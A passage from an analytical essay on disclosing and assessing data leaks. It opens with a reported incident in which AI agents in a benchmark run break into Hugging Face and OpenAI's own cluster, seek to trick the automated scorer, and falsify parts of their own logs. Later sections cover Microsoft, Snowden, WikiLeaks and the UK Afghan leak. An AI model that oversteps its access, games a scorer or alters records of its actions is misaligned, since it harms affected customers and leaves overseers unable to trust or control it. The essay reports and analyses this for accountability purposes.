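The update of 28 July has a similar gap. OpenAI said that, based on its review to date, it had "not identified any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face intrusion. It later disclosed that on 19 July agents had gained administrator access to its own cluster. The earlier statement may have referred only to other companies' systems, but if so, OpenAI should have said that. The statement also did not specify how much OpenAI had reviewed.

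The technical report also disclosed earlier warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and investigators traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI concedes in the report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### What outsiders added

A company can only correct what it knows about, and in this case outsiders found things that the companies had not described.

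One threat-intelligence firm came across two public repositories that the agents used to store files during the attack. It retrieved 510 of 544 items, including stolen files with their contents largely intact, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. The firm sells this kind of monitoring and has an interest in making the find sound important, but the files are direct evidence that anybody could download some of the stolen material. They cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, so they set a minimum on what the agents published but give little indication of the total.

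In September, Reuters reported that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, had found evidence that OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that he and other researchers thought this resembled a search for a way in, though they stressed that there was no evidence of a breach at that time. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, and its August report does describe an agent using an exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file. But the researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond that description. A report can disclose an event without disclosing its extent, and a dated note in the August report could have explained which parts were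 new.

OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties reported them publicly. In one case, involving the software repository RubyGems, OpenAI's staff realised their AI was responsible only after an outside group found the activity, according to two people familiar with the matter. Lawmakers began to ask whether anyone had identified the full scope of the incidents. OpenAI could partly answer that question by publishing what its review covered.

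### The independent review and its limits

The research organisations OpenAI brought in were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), opens with a good example of how to state what a review did not do.

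The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. The visit was planned for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data had gaps. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work and took no payment. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI chose that week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the short post that announced the report.

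The scope of METR and Redwood's review excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes. So the reviewers did not check some of the matters most awkward for OpenAI, such as how it interpreted the warnings in May. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and it was not their job to confirm its claims. OpenAI says that the review informed its analysis, which is true, but readers could easily think that METR and Redwood had endorsed the result.

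OpenAI agreed at the outset that the reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The reviewers state at the top of their report that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers have to trust the reviewers' judgement of what was important, but at least OpenAI didn't make that judgement. The reviewers also disclose that OpenAI's comments on the draft went beyond redactions, and that they changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

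The evidence had defects. The reviewers reconstructed many of the timestamps and studied only agents that had used an improvised message board to share information. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had succeeded in falsifying part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications the reviewers saw were small, but a developer whose account of a leak relies on an AI agent's logs should still say whether it has checked them against records the agent could not alter.

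The review's most important finding for the public account concerned motive. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to generate the benchmark's answers before they attacked Hugging Face, and wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI's August post still names the search for solutions online as a primary driver, though it adds that concern about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the correct answer. The two accounts differ partly in emphasis. But "all evidence suggests" was clearly too strong for 21 July, when OpenAI had been investigating for two days and the motive was at best inferred. Motive matters to the assessment because it affects where investigators look. Intruders trying to understand a scorer may go through the records of other people's test runs rather than the answer files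 that someone seeking answers would look for.

The review examined how the models behaved. It did not test Hugging Face's finding that the intruders reached five customer datasets, so citing it as confirmation of the harm to customers overstates what it shows.

On 29 July, the journalist Forlini wanted to know when OpenAI had realised that its models were responsible, whether more than the two models it had mentioned were involved, and when Hugging Face had told the FBI, if it had. OpenAI answered the first two questions in its August report, saying that it made the connection on 20 July and that two models took part. On 26 August, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had still not published the exact instructions it gave the agents and had not responded when she asked about them. She also found that the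 technical report contained little raw evidence, with no code and no real examples of the agents' messages, although OpenAI's accompanying post does print several messages. OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold the instructions, but it could have stated that it was withholding them and why, so that readers would not have to guess whether the omission was deliberate.

### Microsoft's lost signing key

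Hugging Face and OpenAI corrected most of their errors within days or weeks. Microsoft took much longer in a 2023 case, in which a China-linked hacking group that it calls Storm-0558 read email at US government departments and other organisations. The group had obtained one of Microsoft's secret signing keys, which let it forge proof that it was an authorised user.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
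| 11 July 2023 | Microsoft disclosed the intrusion |
| 6 September 2023 | Microsoft published an explanation of how the group probably got the key |
| November 2023 | Microsoft told the US Cyber Safety Review Board that this explanation was inaccurate |
| 12 March 2024 | Microsoft added a correction to the September post |
| 2 April 2024 | The US government published the Board's report |

In a September post, Microsoft said that a system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, a "crash dump", which included the key by mistake. The group had then found the file through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft called this the most probable mechanism and admitted that it no longer had logs to prove the theft. But it presented the post as the results of a major investigation, and many readers took the matter as settled.

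Microsoft did not publicly acknowledge until March 2024 that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. This was more than six months after the post and about four months after it had told the Board privately. The correction withdrew the crash-dump explanation but kept Microsoft's leading hypothesis that the key had left its secure environment through operational errors.

The Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts that reviewed major cyber incidents, severely criticised the delay. It reported that Microsoft made the correction only as the review was ending and after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

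Microsoft may understandably have been waiting for a better explanation, but it didn't need one to correct the account. In November, it would have been enough to say, "We no longer have evidence for this explanation, and we don't know how the key was lost." In the terms used for AI leaks, the cause had gone from inferred to undetermined. The change mattered to customers because a known route can be closed. If nobody knows how a key got out, another could get out the same way, and customers may want to keep more of their own logs.

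An AI developer that has lost weights could easily repeat this mistake. It will be under pressure to say how the theft happened and may settle on a plausible story while the logs are incomplete. That story will be hard to give up once executives have repeated it to regulators. The company could reduce this risk by stating in its original post what evidence would confirm the explanation and when it will report whether it has found that evidence.

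### Whether frequent revision damages trust

Executives often worry that a company that keeps changing its account will look incompetent or dishonest. This worry has some experimental support. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) found that people who saw a news outlet correct its own mistake ended up with more accurate beliefs but trusted the outlet less.

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports survey experiments on COVID-19 forecasts with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down a forecast's uncertainty could raise support for it in the short term. But when the forecast was later reversed, that gain could shrink and trust in science could fall.

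Neither study tested companies that report a breach, and the analogy is imperfect because a newspaper's readers can ignore a correction, while a customer whose password has leaked needs the right information whatever they think of the company. The two experiments suggest that honesty has a downside, partly because the original statement sounded too sure. This fits the Hugging Face case reasonably well. Hugging Face first said the question about customers was "still being assessed", so it was keeping a promise when it later gave the answer as five datasets. OpenAI's phrase "all evidence" left no such room for a change.

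If a company publishes a false statement, its customers should probably trust the company a little less. Silently editing the statement to avoid this loss of trust is a kind of deception, and it may not work, because journalists and researchers compare versions. Dubach, who followed every revision in the Hugging Face case, did not regard the changes as a failure of public reporting, though he would have objected to silent ones.

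A better objection to frequent revision is that people stop reading. If a page has thirty dated entries and only two matter, readers can easily miss those two. A company can avoid this by immediately publishing any change that would affect what someone does and saving the rest for the next scheduled update. The new description of the five datasets called for immediate publication because people were deciding whether to trust a benchmark. Changing the number of recorded actions by the intruders from "more than 17,000" to about 17,600 could have waited for the scheduled update.

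## How governments report damage they have not fully examined

An organisation can keep updating its account of a leak for years, but its investigators eventually stop work, often before reading all the material. Governments have faced this problem after losing hundreds of thousands of documents at once. Their study of such a loss, called a damage assessment, covers both the harm already done and the harm that could follow. Several of these assessments are at least partly public and old enough to compare with what happened later.

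### Directive 732

US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 732, *Damage Assessments*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments* dates the directive to 27 June 2014, a year after Edward Snowden's leaks from the National Security Agency (NSA) began.

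Under the directive, an agency must carry out an assessment when it knows or suspects that someone has disclosed or compromised classified intelligence without permission in a way that may damage national security. It may also assess a suspected loss, misuse or alteration. Unlike California's AI law, the directive applies even if nobody has been hurt. If the material came from one agency and affects no other, that agency does the assessment. Otherwise the agencies do it together.

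The assessment must contain ten elements, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Required elements |
|---|---|
| The loss | What intelligence got out; how it happened |
| The damage | An evaluation of the impact, including the amount of material and how long the leak lasted; an estimate of actual or potential damage to national security |
| What may follow | Any foreign involvement; the likelihood and consequences of the material spreading further; where more damage may occur if nobody acts |
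| Lessons | The weaknesses that contributed; recommendations, when appropriate; a summary of findings for use after future leaks |

The phrase "actual or potential" lets analysts report damage before anyone can prove it. If a foreign service learns an informant's name, the informant is in danger immediately, even if he is never harmed. But the directive doesn't require analysts to distinguish actual from potential damage, so "serious damage" in an assessment could mean that an operation has collapsed or only that it might. A developer that uses such a phrase should say each time whether it means actual or potential damage.

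The directive separates a damage assessment from an equity review, where "equity" means a stake in the lost material. The equity review identifies what may have been lost, where it came from, which agencies have a stake in it and which operations it could affect. It contains no recommendations or analysis of what the loss means. The analysis comes later, in the damage assessment. The owners of the material can start protecting themselves as soon as they see the equity review, even if analysts argue about the significance of the loss for months. A developer can similarly send each customer its rows of the inventory before anyone has estimated the harm.

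Everyone affected can also check the draft, but only for factual accuracy. This limit is sensible because an embarrassed agency might otherwise bargain over the conclusions.

The directive sets no deadline for assessments and no rule for when to end them. None of its ten elements requires analysts to list what they left unread, so an agency could cover all ten without telling readers that much of the material went unread.

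### China and US nuclear secrets

The 1999 US study of what China had gained from stolen nuclear secrets is the closest government parallel to a theft of model weights. China could build on the material in private, and it had capable scientists who were making progress anyway. (The US government did have one advantage over an AI developer, in that it could spy on the rival's programme.)

The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) gives the public findings of a study led by the intelligence officer Robert Walpole. He told his team to distinguish what they knew, what they didn't know, what they couldn't know, what they judged from evidence and what they speculated from experience. Most of the public findings fit easily into these categories, although the CIA didn't label them that way.

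| Walpole's category | Published finding |
|---|---|
| Know | China obtained classified US nuclear weapons information by espionage |
| Judge from evidence | The information probably accelerated China's programme to develop future weapons |
| Can't know | How much espionage contributed compared with publications, contacts between scientists, leaks to the media and China's own research |
| Don't know | Whether China passed the information to other countries |
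| Speculate | With newer technology in hand, China might worry less about sharing its older technology |

The word "probably" applies to the acceleration, not the theft, so readers can see which part is an inference. The team also explained that the stolen information let China concentrate on promising designs and avoid weaker ones. Help of this kind is very hard to trace because a finished weapon doesn't show which unpromising experiments its designers skipped.

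The team found that the collection effort had not led to any apparent modernisation of China's deployed strategic force. Two weeks earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, President Clinton had given an assurance that China had "only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in 15 years. The two statements agree, but anyone who heard only the president's would have learned nothing about future weapons. An AI developer could make the same omission by reporting only that no rival has released a better model since the theft.

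A senior intelligence official told reporters that the experts couldn't determine how much information China had got from espionage, or even in what form, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). China might have had blueprints, or only remarks that American scientists let slip at conferences. The published findings omit this limit, so someone who read only the findings wouldn't know that the inventory was badly incomplete.

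A panel of outside experts reviewed the study, questioned the team and agreed with the conclusions. In their *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (Jeremiah, Scowcroft and colleagues, 1999), they advised the government to watch for attempts to fill the remaining gaps in China's weapons programme, as a sign of where the programme was heading. They also complained that the agencies had to pull analysts and linguists off other work to do the assessment. Diverting staff in this way is a real drawback of a thorough review and a fair reason to end one.

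Later events did not fully settle how much the stolen secrets had helped China. In May 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox published a more alarming account, which said that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. The main suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, pleaded guilty in 2000 to a single charge of mishandling defence information, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment in jail. In 2015 the Pentagon reported that China had put multiple warheads on its large silo-based missile. This made the 1999 finding that China hadn't deployed such weapons out of date. But it wasn't evidence that the stolen secrets had mattered, because the 1999 findings had also noted that China had been able to do this for years.

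### WikiLeaks

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied military reports from Afghanistan and Iraq, along with diplomatic cables, which WikiLeaks began publishing in 2010. Some of the Afghan reports named people who had helped American forces. On 29 July, four days after the Afghan reports appeared, Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior US military officer, said that WikiLeaks might already have the blood of a soldier or an Afghan family on its hands.

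Mullen was honest to say "might", because nobody had had time to check. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, was more precise in an August letter to the Senate, writing that the review so far had found no sensitive intelligence sources or methods compromised, but that the exposure of Afghans' names was likely to cause significant harm. In the terms used for AI leaks, the effect Mullen described was unassessed, and the harm Gates thought likely was inferred.

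A Defense Department task force finished its assessment in June 2011. The public saw part of it only in 2017, when BuzzFeed News obtained a heavily redacted copy through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The task force didn't expect the Afghan documents to have a significant impact on US operations, but it saw potential for serious damage to informants and the Afghan population. It had high confidence that the Iraq documents would have no direct personal impact on current and former US leaders in Iraq.

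BuzzFeed's headline summed this up as "no real harm", which goes too far. A finding about American leaders does not show whether Iraqi interpreters were harmed, and the redactions make it impossible to tell what else the task force concluded about people at risk.

Robert Carr, the retired general who had led the task force, testified at Manning's sentencing in July 2013. He began to describe an Afghan man killed by the Taliban, who had linked the death to the leak. Under questioning, he conceded that the man's name was not in the documents, and the judge disregarded his testimony about the killing. Carr knew of no other such death. The only apparent confirmation of Mullen's fear had been a claim by the Taliban, who had their own reasons for making it.

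Patrick Kennedy, a senior State Department official, testified that in 2011 the department drafted an assessment of the damage from the leaked cables but never completed it. Diplomatic harm is hard to measure because foreign officials who decide to be less frank with American diplomats seldom say so. Even so, the department could have published what it had and marked the rest undetermined, which would have been better than leaving the draft unfinished.

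At the 2020 London extradition hearings for WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, lawyers for the United States said that some sources named in the leaked documents had later disappeared, but admitted they couldn't prove that the leak was the cause. When Assange pleaded guilty in June 2024, the judge noted that the government had identified no personal victim. No death has been confirmed after 14 years, but whether the leak caused the disappearances remains undetermined, so "nobody was hurt" would still be an overstatement.

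### Snowden

The House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) reports an estimated 1.5 million stolen classified documents and describes a two-year inquiry into how and why Snowden took them and what damage followed.

The 1.5 million estimate is less certain than the word "stolen" suggests. Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA at the time of the leak, told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2014 that the agency had no accurate way of counting what Snowden took. It could only count the documents he had touched and might have downloaded, which came to more than a million. James Clapper, then the head of ODNI, said the same year that Snowden seemed to have taken less than officials first thought. An inventory might therefore list much of the 1.5 million as documents he had access to or opened, and a smaller, unknown number as copied.

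Two reviews of the damage followed, one much broader than the other. The House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) reports that the Defense Department had examined all 1.5 million documents as a precaution, while the intelligence agencies had assessed only a small subset and didn't plan to assess the vast majority. This worried the committee, which concluded that the full scope of the damage remained unknown.

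The summary doesn't give the size of the subset, and it explains the gap only by saying that the two reviews used different methods. The time required was probably part of the reason. At ten minutes a document, 1.5 million documents would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 analysts working for a year. The agencies may also have reasoned that an unpublished document might never have reached a foreign government. Snowden said that he took no files to Russia, while the committee said that he had been in contact with Russian intelligence since he arrived there. Most of the unread documents did little damage if he was telling the truth, but they may have done the most if he wasn't, because a foreign government that has secrets to exploit doesn't publish them.

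Readers of the public version can't judge this, because the committee had to black out much of its evidence. They also had reason to be wary of the report's tone. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) recounts that the committee called Snowden a "serial exaggerator and fabricator" and traced his actions largely to petty disputes at work, and that he and other critics vehemently denied its conclusions. Members of both parties had adopted the report unanimously, so the dispute wasn't simply partisan. But the committee made its report easier to criticize by mixing an attack on Snowden's character with an estimate of the damage, which didn't depend on his motives.

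The agencies stopped assessing the damage long before the releases ended. In 2018 William Evanina, who led US counterintelligence, said journalists had released less than 1% of the documents and that he didn't expect the problem to end soon.

### The Afghan data leak

In February 2022 an official at the UK Ministry of Defence sent a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside government. It appeared to list about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain because their work with British forces had put them in danger, but it also contained hidden data on thousands more. Rimmer (2025), in *The Independent Policy Review*, counts 33,000 lines of data on about 18,800 applicants and their families. The ministry learned of the leak on 14 August 2023, when an anonymous Facebook user posted the details of ten people in the file.

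The ministry feared that the Taliban would get the file and hunt down the people in it, so it asked the High Court for an injunction. The judge went further and granted a superinjunction, which also banned anyone from revealing that the order existed. The superinjunction lasted from 1 September 2023 to 15 July 2025.

Chamberlain (2025), in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited*, the judge's fourth ruling on the case, sets out how the evidence changed. In November 2023 he kept the order in place because the ministry saw a real risk that three things were true: the Taliban didn't yet know of the leak, publicity would lead them to the file, and thousands of people could then be killed or injured. By May 2024 he was less comfortable. The assessments came with many caveats, and he warned that stacking one on another could produce "an edifice with very unsure foundations".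 (If three steps in a chain each have a 70% chance, the chance of all three is only 34%.)

He also saw that secrecy could kill people, because if the Taliban already had the file, those listed wouldn't know to hide or flee. He concluded that the order was probably protecting the roughly 20,000 people the government had offered to relocate, though with a significant chance that it was endangering some of them. For the larger group with no such offer, it was probably doing harm overall. He ordered it lifted. The Court of Appeal overruled him that summer, finding that he hadn't properly compared lifting the order with keeping it, and that publicity would make it virtually certain that the Taliban got the file.

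Early in 2025 the ministry asked Paul Rimmer, a retired official and former deputy chief of Defence Intelligence, to reassess the risk. He found little evidence that the Taliban intended a campaign of retribution. The Taliban had also inherited the previous government's payrolls, medical records and biometric databases, so he inferred that the leaked file was unlikely to add much to the danger that anyone on it already faced. Rimmer was open about much of the basis for this inference. His evidence was often anecdotal. He hadn't analysed the file line by line, and some entries barely identified anyone. He also accepted that nobody would ever be certain that the breach was contained.

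The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records other limits that emerged when MPs questioned him in April 2026. His terms of reference didn't cover separate groups, such as drivers and mechanics, whom the Taliban might not have known about from other records. Because of the superinjunction, he couldn't tell some of the people he interviewed that a leak had happened. This made him less likely to find a campaign if there was one, so his failure to find one is weaker evidence than it would have been after an open inquiry.

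One witness, known as Person A, told Rimmer that the Taliban were deliberately killing people, and named a unit that was hunting Afghan special forces. Rimmer sought corroboration, found none, and told ministers about the account as an example of how he might be wrong. That was good practice, but the public version of his review, condensed from a secret original, refers to an "overwhelming consensus" and leaves the account out, so the public learned of the disagreement only later.

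Rimmer's wording is also inconsistent. In his key conclusions, he calls it "unlikely" that the Taliban would target someone merely for being in the file, but in the body of the review he calls it "highly unlikely". On the US intelligence scale, those terms would correspond to 20–45% and 5–20%. When MPs asked what he meant by "unlikely", he said that he meant what an ordinary person would, and had deliberately given no percentage. This avoided false precision, but ministers need at least a rough number when thousands of people face the same risk, since a risk of one in a hundred among 10,000 people means about 100 victims.

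The judge gave a third version of the finding, summarising Rimmer as concluding that the Taliban "likely already possess the key information in the dataset". Rimmer had written that no evidence pointed clearly to the Taliban having the dataset. Both statements can be true if other records also contain the key information, but someone who reads only the judgment could easily conclude that the Taliban had obtained the dataset.

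Later evidence suggests instead that the leak may have led to killings, but it does not settle the matter. Researchers working with the charity Refugee Legal Support surveyed affected Afghans, and 49 people reported that relatives or colleagues had been killed because of the leak. These are personal accounts, and families can rarely know which list a gunman was using. Killings of former officials were also rising before the leak became public. Rimmer cites 91 documented cases in 2024, up from 83 the year before, with the causes mostly unclear.

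The House of Commons Defence Committee published its report, *Shifting heaven and earth?*, in July 2026. According to a summary by the resettlement group AfghanEvac, *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), the MPs found Rimmer's review coherent and independent, but thought such a review should have been done much sooner. They had also received a wider range of contrary evidence than he had, and declined to treat his review as conclusive about the risk. It is still undetermined whether the Taliban have used the file to find anyone.

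The committee also came across the ministry's refusal of many applications from the "Triples", former members of Afghan units that worked closely with UK Special Forces. One liaison officer had treated silence from British units as confirmation that they held no relevant information. After reviewers rechecked the refusals, partly using payment records that the original caseworkers hadn't seen, the ministry overturned 884 of them.

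### Secrecy and accountability

There was a serious case for keeping the Afghan leak secret at first. The ministry didn't know who had the file, and hundreds of people were still waiting to leave Afghanistan. In February 2024 Chamberlain saw a real possibility that the order had already saved lives. In its announcement *Afghan allies left in danger by years of delay*, the House of Commons Defence Committee accepts that a short period of secrecy may have been justified.

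Secrecy also shielded the assessment that justified it from challenge. Ministers and the courts relied on the ministry's estimate of the danger, while almost nobody who might have disputed it knew that it existed. When Rimmer spoke to outsiders, the estimate changed a great deal. Some of the change was due to the passage of time, but Chamberlain wanted to know how much of Rimmer's material had been available to the original assessors and questioned whether courts should give such assessments so much weight.

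The Public Accounts Committee's *Afghan data breach* puts the estimated cost of the leak at about £850 million, excluding legal costs and compensation. The government's auditors had too little evidence to trust that figure because the ministry hadn't recorded the secret scheme's costs separately.

Rimmer thought that the government might have inadvertently made the file more valuable, because a special relocation scheme and an unprecedented court order to keep the leak secret suggested that it was worth having. A developer that fights unusually hard to suppress news of a leaked model could also make the model more valuable.

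The 1999 study handled the conflict better. The full assessment stayed secret, but congressional committees received it. Outside experts also read it, questioned the team that wrote it, and helped write public findings that matched the secret ones. The public version still left out how little the team knew about how much material was stolen. A developer could copy this arrangement by giving an outside reviewer everything and letting the reviewer write, or at least approve, the public account of what remains unknown.

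It should also set an end date for any secrecy before the secrecy begins. In the Afghan case, the order was originally meant to allow time for a plan to protect people. A plan existed by February 2024, but the order remained in place for another 17 months. With a fixed end date, the ministry would have had to justify extending it, ideally to someone who had also heard from its critics.

### Ending an assessment

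Investigators can reasonably stop when nothing they might still find would change what anyone does. If a company has already replaced every exposed password and warned every customer, another month studying the logs may not protect anybody. Investigators shouldn't stop just because the public has lost interest or the budget year has ended. Whatever their reason for stopping, the final report needs to cover four points.

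The report should give the number of files, logs or people in each unexamined group, not just a phrase like "a small subset", and explain how investigators chose what to read. Reading the most dangerous-looking files first is sensible, but those files can't represent the rest the way a random sample can. Random sampling can justify leaving routine material unread, but it can't rule out a few disastrous files. If analysts had read 3,000 of the Snowden documents chosen at random and found none that could endanger a life, they could have been 95% confident that such documents made up less than 0.1% of the total. In a collection of 1.5 million, that still allows for up to 1,500 such documents.

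Investigators may leave damage unexamined because the records no longer exist, the work would cost too much, or their instructions excluded it. The reason matters because readers can get some of these gaps filled. Parliament could ask for a study of the drivers and mechanics whom Rimmer's terms left out, but it could not recover a deleted log.

A damage report should name the person who decided how much of the remaining risk to accept, because that is a choice that an analyst's estimate of the risk cannot settle. Rimmer told MPs that the defence secretary could have read his review and still decided that he didn't like the risk. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness from the ministry's side said that the review had "established a different risk appetite". A minister told the House of Lords that the review was a very significant element in the government's decision but not the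 only one (Parallel Parliament, 2025), so it would be unfair to treat the decision as Rimmer's.

The word "accepted" is uncomfortable here because the Afghans on the list bore the risk and nobody had asked them. They learned of the leak on the day the order ended, two weeks after the main relocation scheme had closed to new applicants. AfghanEvac reports that the ministry's notice didn't tell them which of their details had leaked. A company can accept a risk to its own revenue, but it has to give other people enough information to protect themselves when the risk falls on them.

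The report should name events that would restart the assessment and set a date for looking again even if nothing has happened, because a general promise to keep things under review doesn't commit anyone to act. The 1999 panel listed signs to watch for, and the Defence Committee asked the government to reassess the risk to Afghan applicants regularly and to report at least once a year. Dates matter because the danger changes. The Court of Appeal expected the Afghan file to become less useful with time. Stolen weights often do too, but a single new discovery can make leaked material more useful again.

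The invented developer from the earlier tables might close its assessment on 31 July like this:

| Open question | Label | Why the work stopped | Who decided | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the intruders read the other 39 customers' chats? | Undetermined | The system kept no record of reads | The head of security, after warning all 39 | A customer finds a sign-in from the intruders' address |
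| Did they use passwords from those chats at six customers that have sent no results? | Unassessed | The developer can't see the customers' own login records | The chief executive, after writing to all six | Results from any of the six |
| Is somebody running a copy of the weights? | Undetermined, 4% at most | Private use leaves no trace that the developer can see | The board, on an outside reviewer's advice | A copy appears, or the traffic records prove incomplete |

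Below the table, the developer should give the date of its next review, say 31 January, and the name of the person responsible for it. It should send the table to its customers as well as to the AI Office, because only the six customers in the second row can answer that question, and they may not know that an answer is needed from them.
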